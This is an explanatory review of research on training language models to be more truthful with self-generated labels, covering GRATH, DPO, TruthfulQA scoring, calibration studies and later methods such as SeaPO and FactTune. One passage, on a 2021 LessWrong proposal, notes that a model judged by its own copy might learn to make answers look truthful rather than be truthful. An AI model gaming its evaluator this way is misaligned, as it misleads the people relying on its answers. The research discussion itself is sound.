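# Training language models to be more truthful on data they generate themselves

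## What does it mean for a model to make its own truthfulness data?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing (pre-training), and developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. These models make false statements, often fluently. Further training on answers marked true or false can help, but someone has to mark them. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a price of about $2,000 for having people check 505 biographies. Because of this cost, researchers are interested in having the model write the training examples itself and judge which are true.

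### From a prompt to a training example

*GRATH* (Chen, Song and Li, 2024) used a prompt that opens with six worked examples. One is the question of where the 1992 Olympics were held, with Barcelona as the correct answer and Los Angeles as the incorrect one. People wrote that pair to show the model the pattern. The prompt then gives a new question and an instruction to generate one correct and one incorrect answer, both plausible, with no explanation.

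The model then continues the pattern. For the question of what cells break down to produce energy, Llama 2 Chat, a small model from Meta, gave "glucose" as its correct answer and "water" as its incorrect one. The question and its two answers form an answer pair. A training step then makes "glucose" more probable relative to "water", using the model's own labels without any person having checked them.

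The same model answered another question about which of several activities wastes water. It gave brushing teeth as the correct answer and taking a shower as the incorrect one, and that pair also went into training. The stored question does not list the activities, which probably made it harder to answer. Both pairs have self-generated labels, which are judgements of true or false made by the model being trained rather than by a person or an outside source.

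### Truthfulness, calibration and abstention

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is therefore perfectly truthful but useless, so the paper scores informativeness separately. Declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", is called abstention.

Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in truthfulness in this sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

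A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it holds at 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers can measure confidence from the probability the model gives an answer, from a number it states when asked, or from repeated sampling. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.

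A well-calibrated model can still be untruthful. Suppose a model has 30% confidence in each of its answers to 100 obscure questions, and 30 of them are right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it states all 100 answers without expressing doubt, it makes 70 false statements. If it abstains on every question, it avoids those falsehoods but also loses the 30 right answers.

### Why models state falsehoods

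Language models give some false answers because they repeat false claims people have written. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that if you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version gave a true but unhelpful answer about mirrors and light. Lin and colleagues call the larger model's answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the text the model learned from. Across the model families they tested, larger models were generally less truthful on such questions, as one would expect if they were simply better at imitating that text.

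Other false answers are guesses that models make when they don't know the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026, which hardly any model could have learned. Pre-training still encourages models to guess, and Tian and colleagues explain why, using the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as an example. A model that always wrote "idk, probably Paris?" would nearly always be right, but it would be penalised heavily whenever the training text was worded differently. The penalty is lower if the model spreads probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones.

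A model can also make errors on things it does know. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give a sample prompt that lists five attempts at naming the third president of the United States: Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson, Washington. Jefferson is correct and is the only name that appears twice, but a user who saw one attempt picked at random would still get a wrong name three times out of five.

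Self-generated labels are most likely to help with errors of this last kind, where the model already ranks the right answer highest and training only has to get the model to state it. This is usually called elicitation, as opposed to teaching new facts. The labels are less certain to help with the mirror example, since a model that has learned the superstition may label it correct. In the kiosk example, self-labelling can't supply the colour, so the best outcome is for the model to abstain.

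### TruthfulQA and its two multiple-choice scores

Much of the early evidence on self-made truthfulness data comes from a single test, TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on GPT-3, and threw out the ones it consistently got right. They kept the remaining 437 and wrote 380 similar questions without trying them on the model. In 2021 the best model truthfully answered 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

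Those figures come from people grading written answers, which is slow. The multiple-choice version dispenses with the graders. It takes a fixed list of true and false answers and computes how probable the model finds each one. MC1 offers a single true answer among false ones and counts how often the true one gets the highest probability. MC2 offers several true answers and reports their share of the total probability. Here is the mirror question with invented numbers, before and after some training:

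| Answer | True? | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mirror shatters | Yes (the MC1 answer) | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| You may cut yourself | Yes (MC2 only) | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| You get seven years of bad luck | No | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Someone in the house will die | No | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Before training, the model gives the bad-luck answer a probability of 0.007 and the shattering-mirror answer 0.006, so it scores zero on MC1 for this question. Its MC2 score is 0.009 out of 0.018, or 50%. After training, the bad-luck answer has lost a little probability and nothing else has changed. The MC1 score rises to full marks, while MC2 rises to 0.009 out of 0.016, about 56%. The model does not write any text in either case. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the test's creators, also warns that a model may do well by picking the odd one out.

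### Two ways to train on an answer pair

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler method. It makes the correct answer more probable and doesn't use the incorrect one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to replace a more laborious procedure. In that procedure, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the language model is then trained to get a high reward without changing too much from its starting point.

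Their shortcut rests on some algebra. Write r(q, a) for the reward of answer a to question q, π_ref for the starting model, and β for the strength of the penalty on straying. The model that strikes the best balance gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(a|q) · exp(r(q, a)/β). Turn that around, and the reward equals β log[π(a|q)/π_ref(a|q)] plus a term that depends only on the question. Under the standard model of preferences (Bradley–Terry), the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The term for the question cancels, and with it the need for a separate reward model. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

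−log σ( β log[π(a_T|q)/π_ref(a_T|q)] − β log[π(a_F|q)/π_ref(a_F|q)] )

Here q is the question, a_T the answer treated as correct and a_F the answer treated as incorrect. π(a|q) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref(a|q) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy. The logarithms are natural. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the loss respond more sharply to each departure from the reference model, so a smaller departure is enough to make the loss low.

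This example uses the Olympics pair, with invented numbers and β = 0.1. The reference model gives Barcelona a probability of 0.20 and Los Angeles 0.10. The model in training starts out identical to the reference model, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Some steps later, it gives Barcelona 0.30 and Los Angeles 0.05. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.405 and −0.693. The difference between the logarithms is 1.099, and multiplying it by β gives 0.110. Since σ(0.110) is 0.527, the loss has fallen to 0.640.

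Now suppose Barcelona's probability had fallen to 0.18 and Los Angeles's to 0.03. The ratios would be 0.9 and 0.3, the first again three times the second, and the loss would be the same 0.640. DPO rewards a wider gap between the two answers, even if the correct answer becomes less likely.

The formula also doesn't refer to the truth. If the model had labelled Los Angeles correct, the same formula would make Barcelona less likely. Chen and colleagues found pairs in their own data where the answer labelled correct was wrong. They suggest that the model may learn more from the relative difference between the two answers than from whether either is true.

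The training method matters even when people supply the answers. When Chen, Song and Li trained Llama 2 Chat on human-annotated answers to science questions, SFT lowered its MC1 score from 30.2% to 22.4%, while DPO raised it to 36.7%.

### What "without human labels" leaves in

In this literature, the phrase usually means that no person marks the model's answers as true or false. Human judgement can still affect the data in other ways.

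| Human input | How it gets in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | People choose or write what the model will answer | Chen and colleagues took theirs from ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions |
| Worked examples | Examples in the prompt show the format, and also what counts as correct | The six pairs in the same prompt, the Olympics pair among them |
| Consistency rules | A person writes down which labels cannot stand together | Two contradictory answers cannot both be true |
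| A larger model | A model that has itself learned from human judgements prepares the data | Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write prompts, split texts into single claims and turn the claims into questions |
| The starting model | Its developers have already tuned it on people's preferences | Llama 2 Chat |
| Training settings | Researchers watch a human-labelled test while deciding how long to train | Chen and colleagues settled on 1,000 steps, where TruthfulQA scores levelled off |

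One of the six worked examples asks for the square root of banana and gives "I have no comment" as the correct reply. The model therefore sees TruthfulQA's own convention for declining to answer before it writes any pairs.

### Why anyone expected this to work

An early version of the idea appeared in October 2021 on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI safety. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021) proposed asking a model questions, having a second copy of it judge whether the answers were truthful, and training the first copy to give answers that the judge would accept more often. ryan_greenblatt did not expect much from this, because the model would probably learn to phrase its answers so that they looked more truthful to itself, and any real gain might not extend beyond the training questions. One commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning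 was unnecessary, since one could fine-tune on the answers that the judge accepted. Another had heard of similar experiments, mostly unpublished, that did help.

The proposal requires a model that can judge its own answers better than chance. The following year, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic provided the first substantial evidence that models can do this. They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability it assigned to "true" P(True). On trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and coding, answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. When the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them, it judged short answers more accurately.

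The "mostly" in the title "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" is fair, because P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. Good calibration took around twenty examples from the same test, which are in effect a small set of human labels. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. This may be because a model's own answers lie close to the line between what it accepts and what it rejects, or because the model is overconfident.

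Later work has examined which stages of training produce this self-knowledge and which weaken it. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training should produce calibration as a by-product. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that confidence, and training tends to correct errors that are this easy to fix. In their tests, models fresh from pre-training were well calibrated when they gave short answers, but models with further instruction training were not reliably so. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same loss of calibration in six open-weight models and attributed part of it to the answers being presented as the model's own. They showed each model identically worded answers, either as its own reply or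 as something the user had written. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as their own.

Frontier models are also still overconfident. *ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, scores 15 models by the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better. On its four-option questions, a random guesser who always states 25% would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, though the best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six laboratories, found that the models stated a confidence of about 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%). GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, right or wrong, while Claude Fable 5 spread them out more.

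Overconfidence may do little harm when a model makes answer pairs. If the model overstates its confidence in both answers by 16 points, their order stays the same, and DPO uses only the order. It matters more that the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well 33 models did this in March and April 2026, using 1,500 exam-style questions. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average on factual recall was 0.703, which is better than chance but still means that a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one roughly three times in ten. These comparisons are also across different questions, whereas an answer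 pair contains two answers to the same question, so the scores are only an indirect guide to how many pairs a model would label correctly.

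## Can a model learn from correct and incorrect answers it wrote itself?

The glucose and wasted-water pairs come from GRATH ("gradual self-truthifying"), the most direct attempt to train a model on answer pairs it wrote itself. Chen and colleagues used it to raise the MC1 score of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on TruthfulQA from 30% to 55%. The best 70-billion-parameter model in their comparison scored 40%. In an appendix, they report that when the trained model wrote out its answers, an automatic judge found fewer than 9% of them correct, down from 24% before training.

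### The method, step by step

The questions come from the training set of ARC-Challenge. Chen and colleagues took the six worked examples in the prompt from TruthfulQA's primer, a short set of sample questions and answers that testers usually place before the test questions. Besides the Olympics and the square root of banana, the examples cover US life expectancy, the president in 1955, Eisenhower's party and how a telescope works. The researchers discarded replies that did not follow the format, which left 1,092 pairs.

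They trained the model on these pairs with 1,000 steps of DPO. A round took only about an hour on a single graphics card because they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

In the second round, the trained model answers the same questions again. Its new correct answers replace the old ones, because a more truthful model should write truer answers. The incorrect answers stay the same. The model then trains for another 1,000 steps of DPO, using the first-round model as the reference model instead of the original. The main results come from the model after this second round.

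The examples in Chen and colleagues' paper do not quite fit this description. The incorrect answer about cells changed from "water" to "oxygen" in the second round, although the algorithm should have kept "water".

### Gains on the multiple-choice test

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 30.23 → 54.71 | 45.32 → 69.10 | 48.14 → 46.88 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 28.03 → 44.68 | 43.95 → 57.66 | 54.61 → 52.57 |
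| Zephyr, 7B | 42.23 → 53.86 | 57.83 → 66.73 | 60.70 → 51.39 |

All three models gained more than 11 points on MC1. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. Chen and colleagues write that GRATH preserves the models' other abilities. This is roughly true of the two Llama models, but hard to reconcile with Zephyr's loss of more than 9 points. Guessing would score about 25%, so Zephyr lost around a quarter of what it had scored above chance.

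More surprisingly, one round of GRATH, with labels that nobody had checked, brought Llama 2 Chat to 41.25% on MC1, while DPO on the official, human-checked answers from ARC-Challenge brought it only to 36.7%. On Zephyr, DPO on the official answers even lowered MC1 by 4.2 points.

Chen and colleagues also compared GRATH with two methods that work on a model's internal activity, RepE and ITI. RepE reached 43.45%. ITI scored the same as the untrained model to two decimal places on four of five tests, so it may not have worked properly in their evaluation.

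### Why the model's own answers beat the answer key

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the domain gap, their term for how much the training data differ from the test. They made several sets of 700 pairs from ARC questions, and the set made with TruthfulQA's worked examples in the prompt gave the best results. Scores were lower when the worked examples came from another dataset, HaluEval, and when the prompt kept the TruthfulQA examples but added ARC's official answers for the model to draw on. The official answers should have made the model's labels more accurate, but the researchers infer that they also made its answers less similar in style to the test.

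In another experiment, they trained on 700 of TruthfulQA's questions, with its human-written answers, and tested on the remaining 117. Before training, they rewrote the answers in Shakespearean English, more heavily in some runs than in others. The heavier the rewriting, the lower the MC1 and MC2 scores. Unless the rewriting garbled the meaning, the answers were as true as before, so the scores must depend a good deal on wording. Some of GRATH's lead over the answer key is therefore probably due to the six worked examples, which show the model how TruthfulQA answers are worded.

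Chen and colleagues also measured how different the two answers in a pair are. They used the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that Llama 2 Chat's last layer produces for each answer. The average distance rose from 65.94 in the first round's pairs to 87.80 in the second's. When they trained the original model separately on each set of pairs, the model trained on the second set scored higher. They conclude that a greater distance makes the trained model more truthful.

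This experiment does not isolate the effect of distance, because the second set's correct answers may also have been true more often. Their form changed too, with the answer about cells going from a full sentence to the single word "Glucose". If the incorrect answer in that pair was still a full sentence, the distance could have grown for reasons unrelated to truth.

### What further rounds do

MC1 usually peaks after three or four rounds of DPO. After that, scores fall on every test Chen and colleagues ran, including TruthfulQA. MC2 fails sooner and has no numerical value from the third round on.

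The likely cause is that the model gives every listed answer a probability so low that the computer rounds it to zero. MC2, a share of the total probability, then becomes zero divided by zero, while MC1 still gives a number because it only ranks the answers. The best scores therefore come at about the point where the model gives almost no probability to ordinary sentences.

DPO permits this because its loss can fall while both answers become less likely. GRATH also moves the reference model each round, so training never penalises the total distance from the original. When Chen and colleagues kept the original model as the reference for ten rounds, MC2 stayed defined and the other abilities held steady, but the gains were slower, and MC1 reached 48.4%. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* that methods using self-made data often fail to improve consistently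 from round to round.

A comparison with IPO and RSO, two methods related to DPO, casts some doubt on the second round as well. In the first round the three methods gave similar MC1 scores (41.25% for DPO, 41.49% for IPO and 38.43% for RSO). The second round added 13.5 points with DPO, 2.9 with IPO and 1.5 with RSO. IPO was designed to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns its training pairs too closely and does worse on everything else. DPO's second-round gain, which produces the headline score, may therefore be partly overfitting.

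### What the trained model writes

The first version of the paper, from January 2024, tested only multiple choice. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year adds a test of written answers. The model answers each TruthfulQA question in a sentence or two, and davinci-002, an OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for the job, judges whether the answer is correct. Two cruder measures check whether the text is more similar to the closest true answer than to the closest false one. ROUGE-1 compares the words, while BLEURT uses a trained model to compare meaning.

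| Version of Llama 2 Chat 7B | MC1 | MC2 | Judge | BLEURT | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2 | 45.3 | 24.2 | 51.8 | 46.0 |
| One round | 41.3 | 56.2 | 25.5 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Two rounds (the headline model) | 54.7 | 69.1 | 8.69 | 54.6 | 34.6 |
| Ten rounds, original model as reference | 48.4 | 64.3 | 24.4 | 60.5 | 51.0 |

The judge's scores work out to about 198 correct answers out of 817 before training and 71 after two rounds. The model that became best at ranking true answers above false ones also became much worse at writing true ones. Such judges make mistakes, particularly on oddly worded text, but ROUGE-1 also fell sharply.

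One round did no harm. Its 1.3-point gain in the judge's score amounts to about 11 questions and could be chance. Chen and colleagues recommend ten rounds with the original reference model for good results on both kinds of test. That advice is based on the similarity measures, since the judge's score barely changed (24.2% to 24.4%).

DPO works directly on the kind of probabilities that MC1 and MC2 measure, and these can change without the model writing better answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a related effect in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. DPO made the model's confidence less well calibrated, whereas SFT on the same data left it well calibrated.

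No independent group appears to have published a replication of GRATH, so these figures all come from its inventors.

### Do the labels have to be right?

Chen and colleagues reported errors in their data. In one ARC question, a boat sails northeast on a river that flows north, and the task is to say which way the wind is pushing it. The answer is east. Llama 2 Chat gave "North" as its correct answer and "South" as its incorrect one, and it repeated the mistake in the second round. Training on data with such errors still raised the scores, so they suggested that the relative difference between the two answers in a pair is what matters.

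They did not test this idea. They could have used the ARC answer key to count how many of the 1,092 supposedly correct answers were wrong, but they give only examples. If few were wrong, the good pairs could account for the whole gain. The boat pair is also a poor example of a relative difference, because north is no closer to east than south is.

If the explanation is right, a model should benefit from training on pairs of wrong answers in which the preferred one is less wrong. SFT on the preferred answers alone should do little, and swapping which answer is preferred should remove the benefit. Other researchers have since run experiments of this kind.

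Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained Llama 3 8B only on wrong answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, used an answer key to remove the right ones, and paired up the rest. In most runs GPT-4o, a much stronger model, picked the less wrong answer in each pair. Accuracy across four tasks rose by 4.5 points on average. They scored one task, writing biographies, with FActScore, the share of claims in a text that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports. In the best run on Llama's own texts with GPT-4o's rankings, the average FActScore of the flawed biographies rose from 53% to 68%.

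Right answers still helped. In Knowledge Crosswords, one of the tasks, the model fills three blanks in a set of linked facts. Training on pairs that ranked a right answer above a wrong one raised accuracy there from 55.5% to 80.5%, while training on wrong-only pairs reached 62.7% at best. On a shortest-path puzzle, however, the wrong-only pairs did better.

When a model labels its own answers, the difficulty is ranking them correctly. Among the pairs with the largest differences in score, GPT-4o picked the more accurate of two Llama biographies about 80% of the time. Llama, scoring its own biographies the same way, did so 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance. GPT-4o was also about a fifth less accurate when judging its own answers than when judging other models' answers. GRATH avoids this kind of judging by asking the model to write one answer that is meant to be false, which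 may be easier than deciding which of two answers with unintended mistakes is more accurate.

### A closer test of the relative difference

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to GRATH's. They had Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answer the same 50,000 prompts, then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's. No person or model labelled the pairs. They assumed only that the larger model's answers are better on average.

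| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 53.4 | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the smaller model's | 55.6 | 64.3 |
| DPO, the smaller model's answers over its own | 54.6 | 63.2 |

As the relative-difference explanation predicts, SFT and the reversed pairs both did harm, while pairs in the right order helped. But the TruthfulQA score rose by only half a point, compared with 11 points on MC1 for one round of GRATH. Geng and colleagues drew their prompts from a general-purpose training set and did not use TruthfulQA's worked examples, which may explain part of the difference.

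The gains were larger for a checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B that had been through SFT but not preference training. Both answers in each pair came from other models, and even the preferred one came from a weak model. Training Tülu to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B over those from the 0.5B version raised its TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 52.1, although the 1.5B model itself scored only 46.5. Training it to prefer the 3B version's answers over the 1.5B version's raised the score to 57.7. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the same training raised Tülu's score only from 29.6 to 31.7. This pattern is what one would expect if training mostly elicits what a model already knows.

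The size of the difference also mattered. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu gained more as the average difference in rating grew, up to about 0.55, and then the gains levelled off. This resembles Chen and colleagues' finding about distance, but ratings are more clearly a measure of quality. Two datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the largest Qwen model and the rejected answers came from other models that were also much stronger than Tülu, so training made good answers of both kinds less likely.

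DPO can exaggerate a difference between preferred and rejected answers far beyond what appears in either. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.2 3B, which normally put about six bold headings in an answer, to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. The model began to write 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. The same thing could happen with any accidental difference between a model's correct and incorrect answers, such as length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives an example from a reading test in which the rejected answer was factually correct and differed from the preferred one only in style. The paper's remedy is to reverse such pairs.

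### When two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from a relative difference can work, for a much simpler learner than a language model. The learner, or student, is a classifier that answers yes or no (a logistic regression). It trains to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. Let α be a classifier's agreement with the truth, which is 1 if it is always right, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it is always wrong. With enough input features and a suitable length of training, the student very probably improves if this quantity is above zero:

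κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 · E

Here α_c belongs to the preferred teacher, α_r to the rejected teacher and α_0 to the student. E is how much the student's errors overlap with the preferred teacher's, minus how much they overlap with the rejected teacher's.

A student with α_0 = 0.8 is right about 80% of the time, and teachers with α_c = 0.5 and α_r = 0.2 are right about 67% and 56% of the time. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, E is 0 and κ is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, so the student improves even though both teachers are less accurate. Geng and colleagues show that with many input features, most pairs of teachers have errors nearly unrelated to the student's.

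This condition is much harder to meet when a model makes its own labels. Suppose the student is its own preferred teacher, and the rejected labels are the opposite of the ones it would give. Then α_c − α_r is 1.6 and E is 0.72, so κ is 1.6 × 0.36 − 0.8 × 0.72 = 0. The proof no longer guarantees any improvement, because training only pushes the student further in the direction it already points. The proof therefore gives little support to GRATH, which could still work because a language model is far more complicated than this classifier and its false answers are not exact opposites of its true ones.

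### Later methods in which a model writes the answers

The later methods closest to GRATH all use some outside help. In *REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes both answers in each pair. It answers a question once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer it gave with the passage. In later steps, the current model's answer becomes the preferred one and the previous model's answer the rejected one. A separate model scores how well the passage supports each answer and removes pairs whose scores are too close. The method also tests the model after each of these later steps and moves on when the test score stops rising, a sensible guard against the decline that GRATH showed.

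However, REFO aims for faithfulness to a given text, which may be false. In one of its examples, a passage claims that the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes. A model that is faithful to this passage would give an untruthful answer by repeating that number.

*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) also prompts for both a truthful and a made-up answer, but uses them to train a detector of false statements. Its prompt for the made-up answer includes the correct answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds a factual accuracy label to each answer, because people do not always prefer the accurate answer.

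In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) have the model write only the wrong answers. They start with good answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from several models with ratings by GPT-4. The model in training then rewrites each good answer to include a factual error, a logical error or a made-up claim. In one example, the question is why people need to drink water every day, and the made-up answer is that water contains tiny robots that fix your bones. They train the model with KTO, a method related to DPO that needs answers marked good or bad, but not in pairs. For comparison, they ran the same training with UltraFeedback's own rejected answers.

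| Model | MC1 before | With UltraFeedback's rejected answers | With the model's own injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 30.5 | 31.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.4 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.2 | 38.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.5 |

For the 7B and 8B models, the gains are about as large as GRATH's. Both kinds of training used the same good answers, so the improvement over the third column must come from the wrong answers. A deliberate error probably gives a clearer contrast than a rejected answer that may be nearly as good as the preferred one. Some other scores fell, with Llama 3 8B dropping from 68.5 to 62.9 on BBH, a test of reasoning.

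SeaPO's main results measure truthfulness only by MC1 and MC2, which both rose in GRATH while the written answers got worse. The largest model tested, which is small by 2026 standards, barely improved even on these scores. Its MC1 rose by one point and its MC2 slipped from 69.2 to 69.1. Rao and colleagues observe that this kind of training reduces false statements most in models below 8 billion parameters, while larger models gain more in reasoning.

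## Can a model's confidence stand in for the labels?

GRATH and SeaPO prompt the model to write either a true or a false answer. But a model's biography or medical explanation usually mixes true and false claims, even when the prompt asks only for true ones. Another approach is to let the model write several texts as usual, then rank them by its confidence in their claims. Tian and colleagues called their version FactTune-MC, for model confidence. It raised the share of correct claims in Llama 2's biographies about three quarters as much as labels from Wikipedia did, but helped much less on medical questions.

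### From repeated answers to a ranking

The model writes ten texts for each prompt, such as a request for a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft. GPT-3.5 splits each text into single claims and turns each claim into a question. If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half the answers might be "cello" and half "basketball", which would look like uncertainty about the instrument. GPT-3.5's instructions therefore steer it towards narrower questions, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"

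The model then answers each question 20 times. A simple program groups answers that use the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". The share of answers in the largest group becomes the claim's score, and the average over all claims becomes the text's score. Here are some claims about Yo-Yo Ma, with invented counts:

| Claim | Largest group among 20 answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He plays the cello | 19 answers of "cello" | 0.95 |
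| He was born in Paris | 15 answers of "Paris" | 0.75 |
| He was born in 1955 | 11 answers of "1955" | 0.55 |
| He first performed at the age of ten | 5 answers of "five" | 0.25 |

Suppose biography A contains the first three claims. Its score is (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.55)/3 = 0.75. Biography B replaces his birth year with his age at his first performance, so it scores 0.65. A becomes the preferred text and B the rejected one, and DPO trains the model to favor A over B. Ten biographies per person give 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yield up to 13,320 pairs.

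In the last row of the table, the claim is that Yo-Yo Ma was ten. The largest group of answers is "five", but the claim still scores 0.25. As Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, the score measures how confident the model is about the question, whatever claim is in the text. Suppose biography C says only that Ma is a flautist born in Paris. The question about his instrument is unchanged and 19 answers are still "cello", so the false claim scores 0.95. C averages 0.85, higher than A, even though every claim in A is true.

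This probably does limited damage, because a model that answers "cello" 19 times out of 20 will seldom write "flautist" in a biography. C also wins because it leaves out the birth year, which is harder to dismiss. Leaving out a text's least certain claim raises the average, even if that claim is more likely right than wrong.

### How close confidence comes to Wikipedia

For comparison, Tian and colleagues also trained a version called FactTune-FS, ranking the texts with FActScore, which uses a small model to check each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article. Both versions begin with SFT on all the sampled texts and then apply DPO to the ranked pairs. The table gives averages per text for 7-billion-parameter models, tested on texts about 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data.

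| Model and task | Training | Correct facts | Errors | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, biographies | SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% |
| | Confidence labels | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% |
| | Wikipedia labels | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% |
| Llama 2, medical | SFT only | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| | Confidence labels | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
| | Wikipedia labels | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Llama 1, biographies | SFT only | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8% |
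| | Confidence labels | 10.59 | 2.94 | 78.3% |
| | Wikipedia labels | 14.81 | 3.75 | 81.2% |
| Llama 1, medical | SFT only | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0% |
| | Confidence labels | 12.31 | 6.88 | 64.2% |
| | Wikipedia labels | 10.88 | 4.50 | 70.7% |

Training on Wikipedia labels or confidence labels reduced errors in Llama 2's biographies about equally. Correct facts rose by almost five per biography with Wikipedia labels but fell by about one with confidence labels. With confidence labels, Llama 1's biographies lost about three correct facts each but also more than nine errors, which most readers would consider a good trade.

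Confidence labels did worst on Llama 1's medical answers, where the number of errors went up. The share of correct facts still rose slightly because the answers contained more facts overall. When Tian and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 Chat, medical errors also rose, from 5.50 to 5.69. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. One worked example in the medical prompt is the question of whether the symptoms of breast cancer include a lump in or near the breast. This kind of question contains the claim, so a model that tends to answer yes would give the claim a high score whether or not it was true.

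In some of the sample texts, training seems to have elicited knowledge the model already had. After SFT alone, Llama 1 wrote that the businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai. After training on confidence labels, it correctly gave his birthplace as Aden, in Yemen. But the same model dated Greta Gerwig's film *Lady Bird* to 2012, five years too early.

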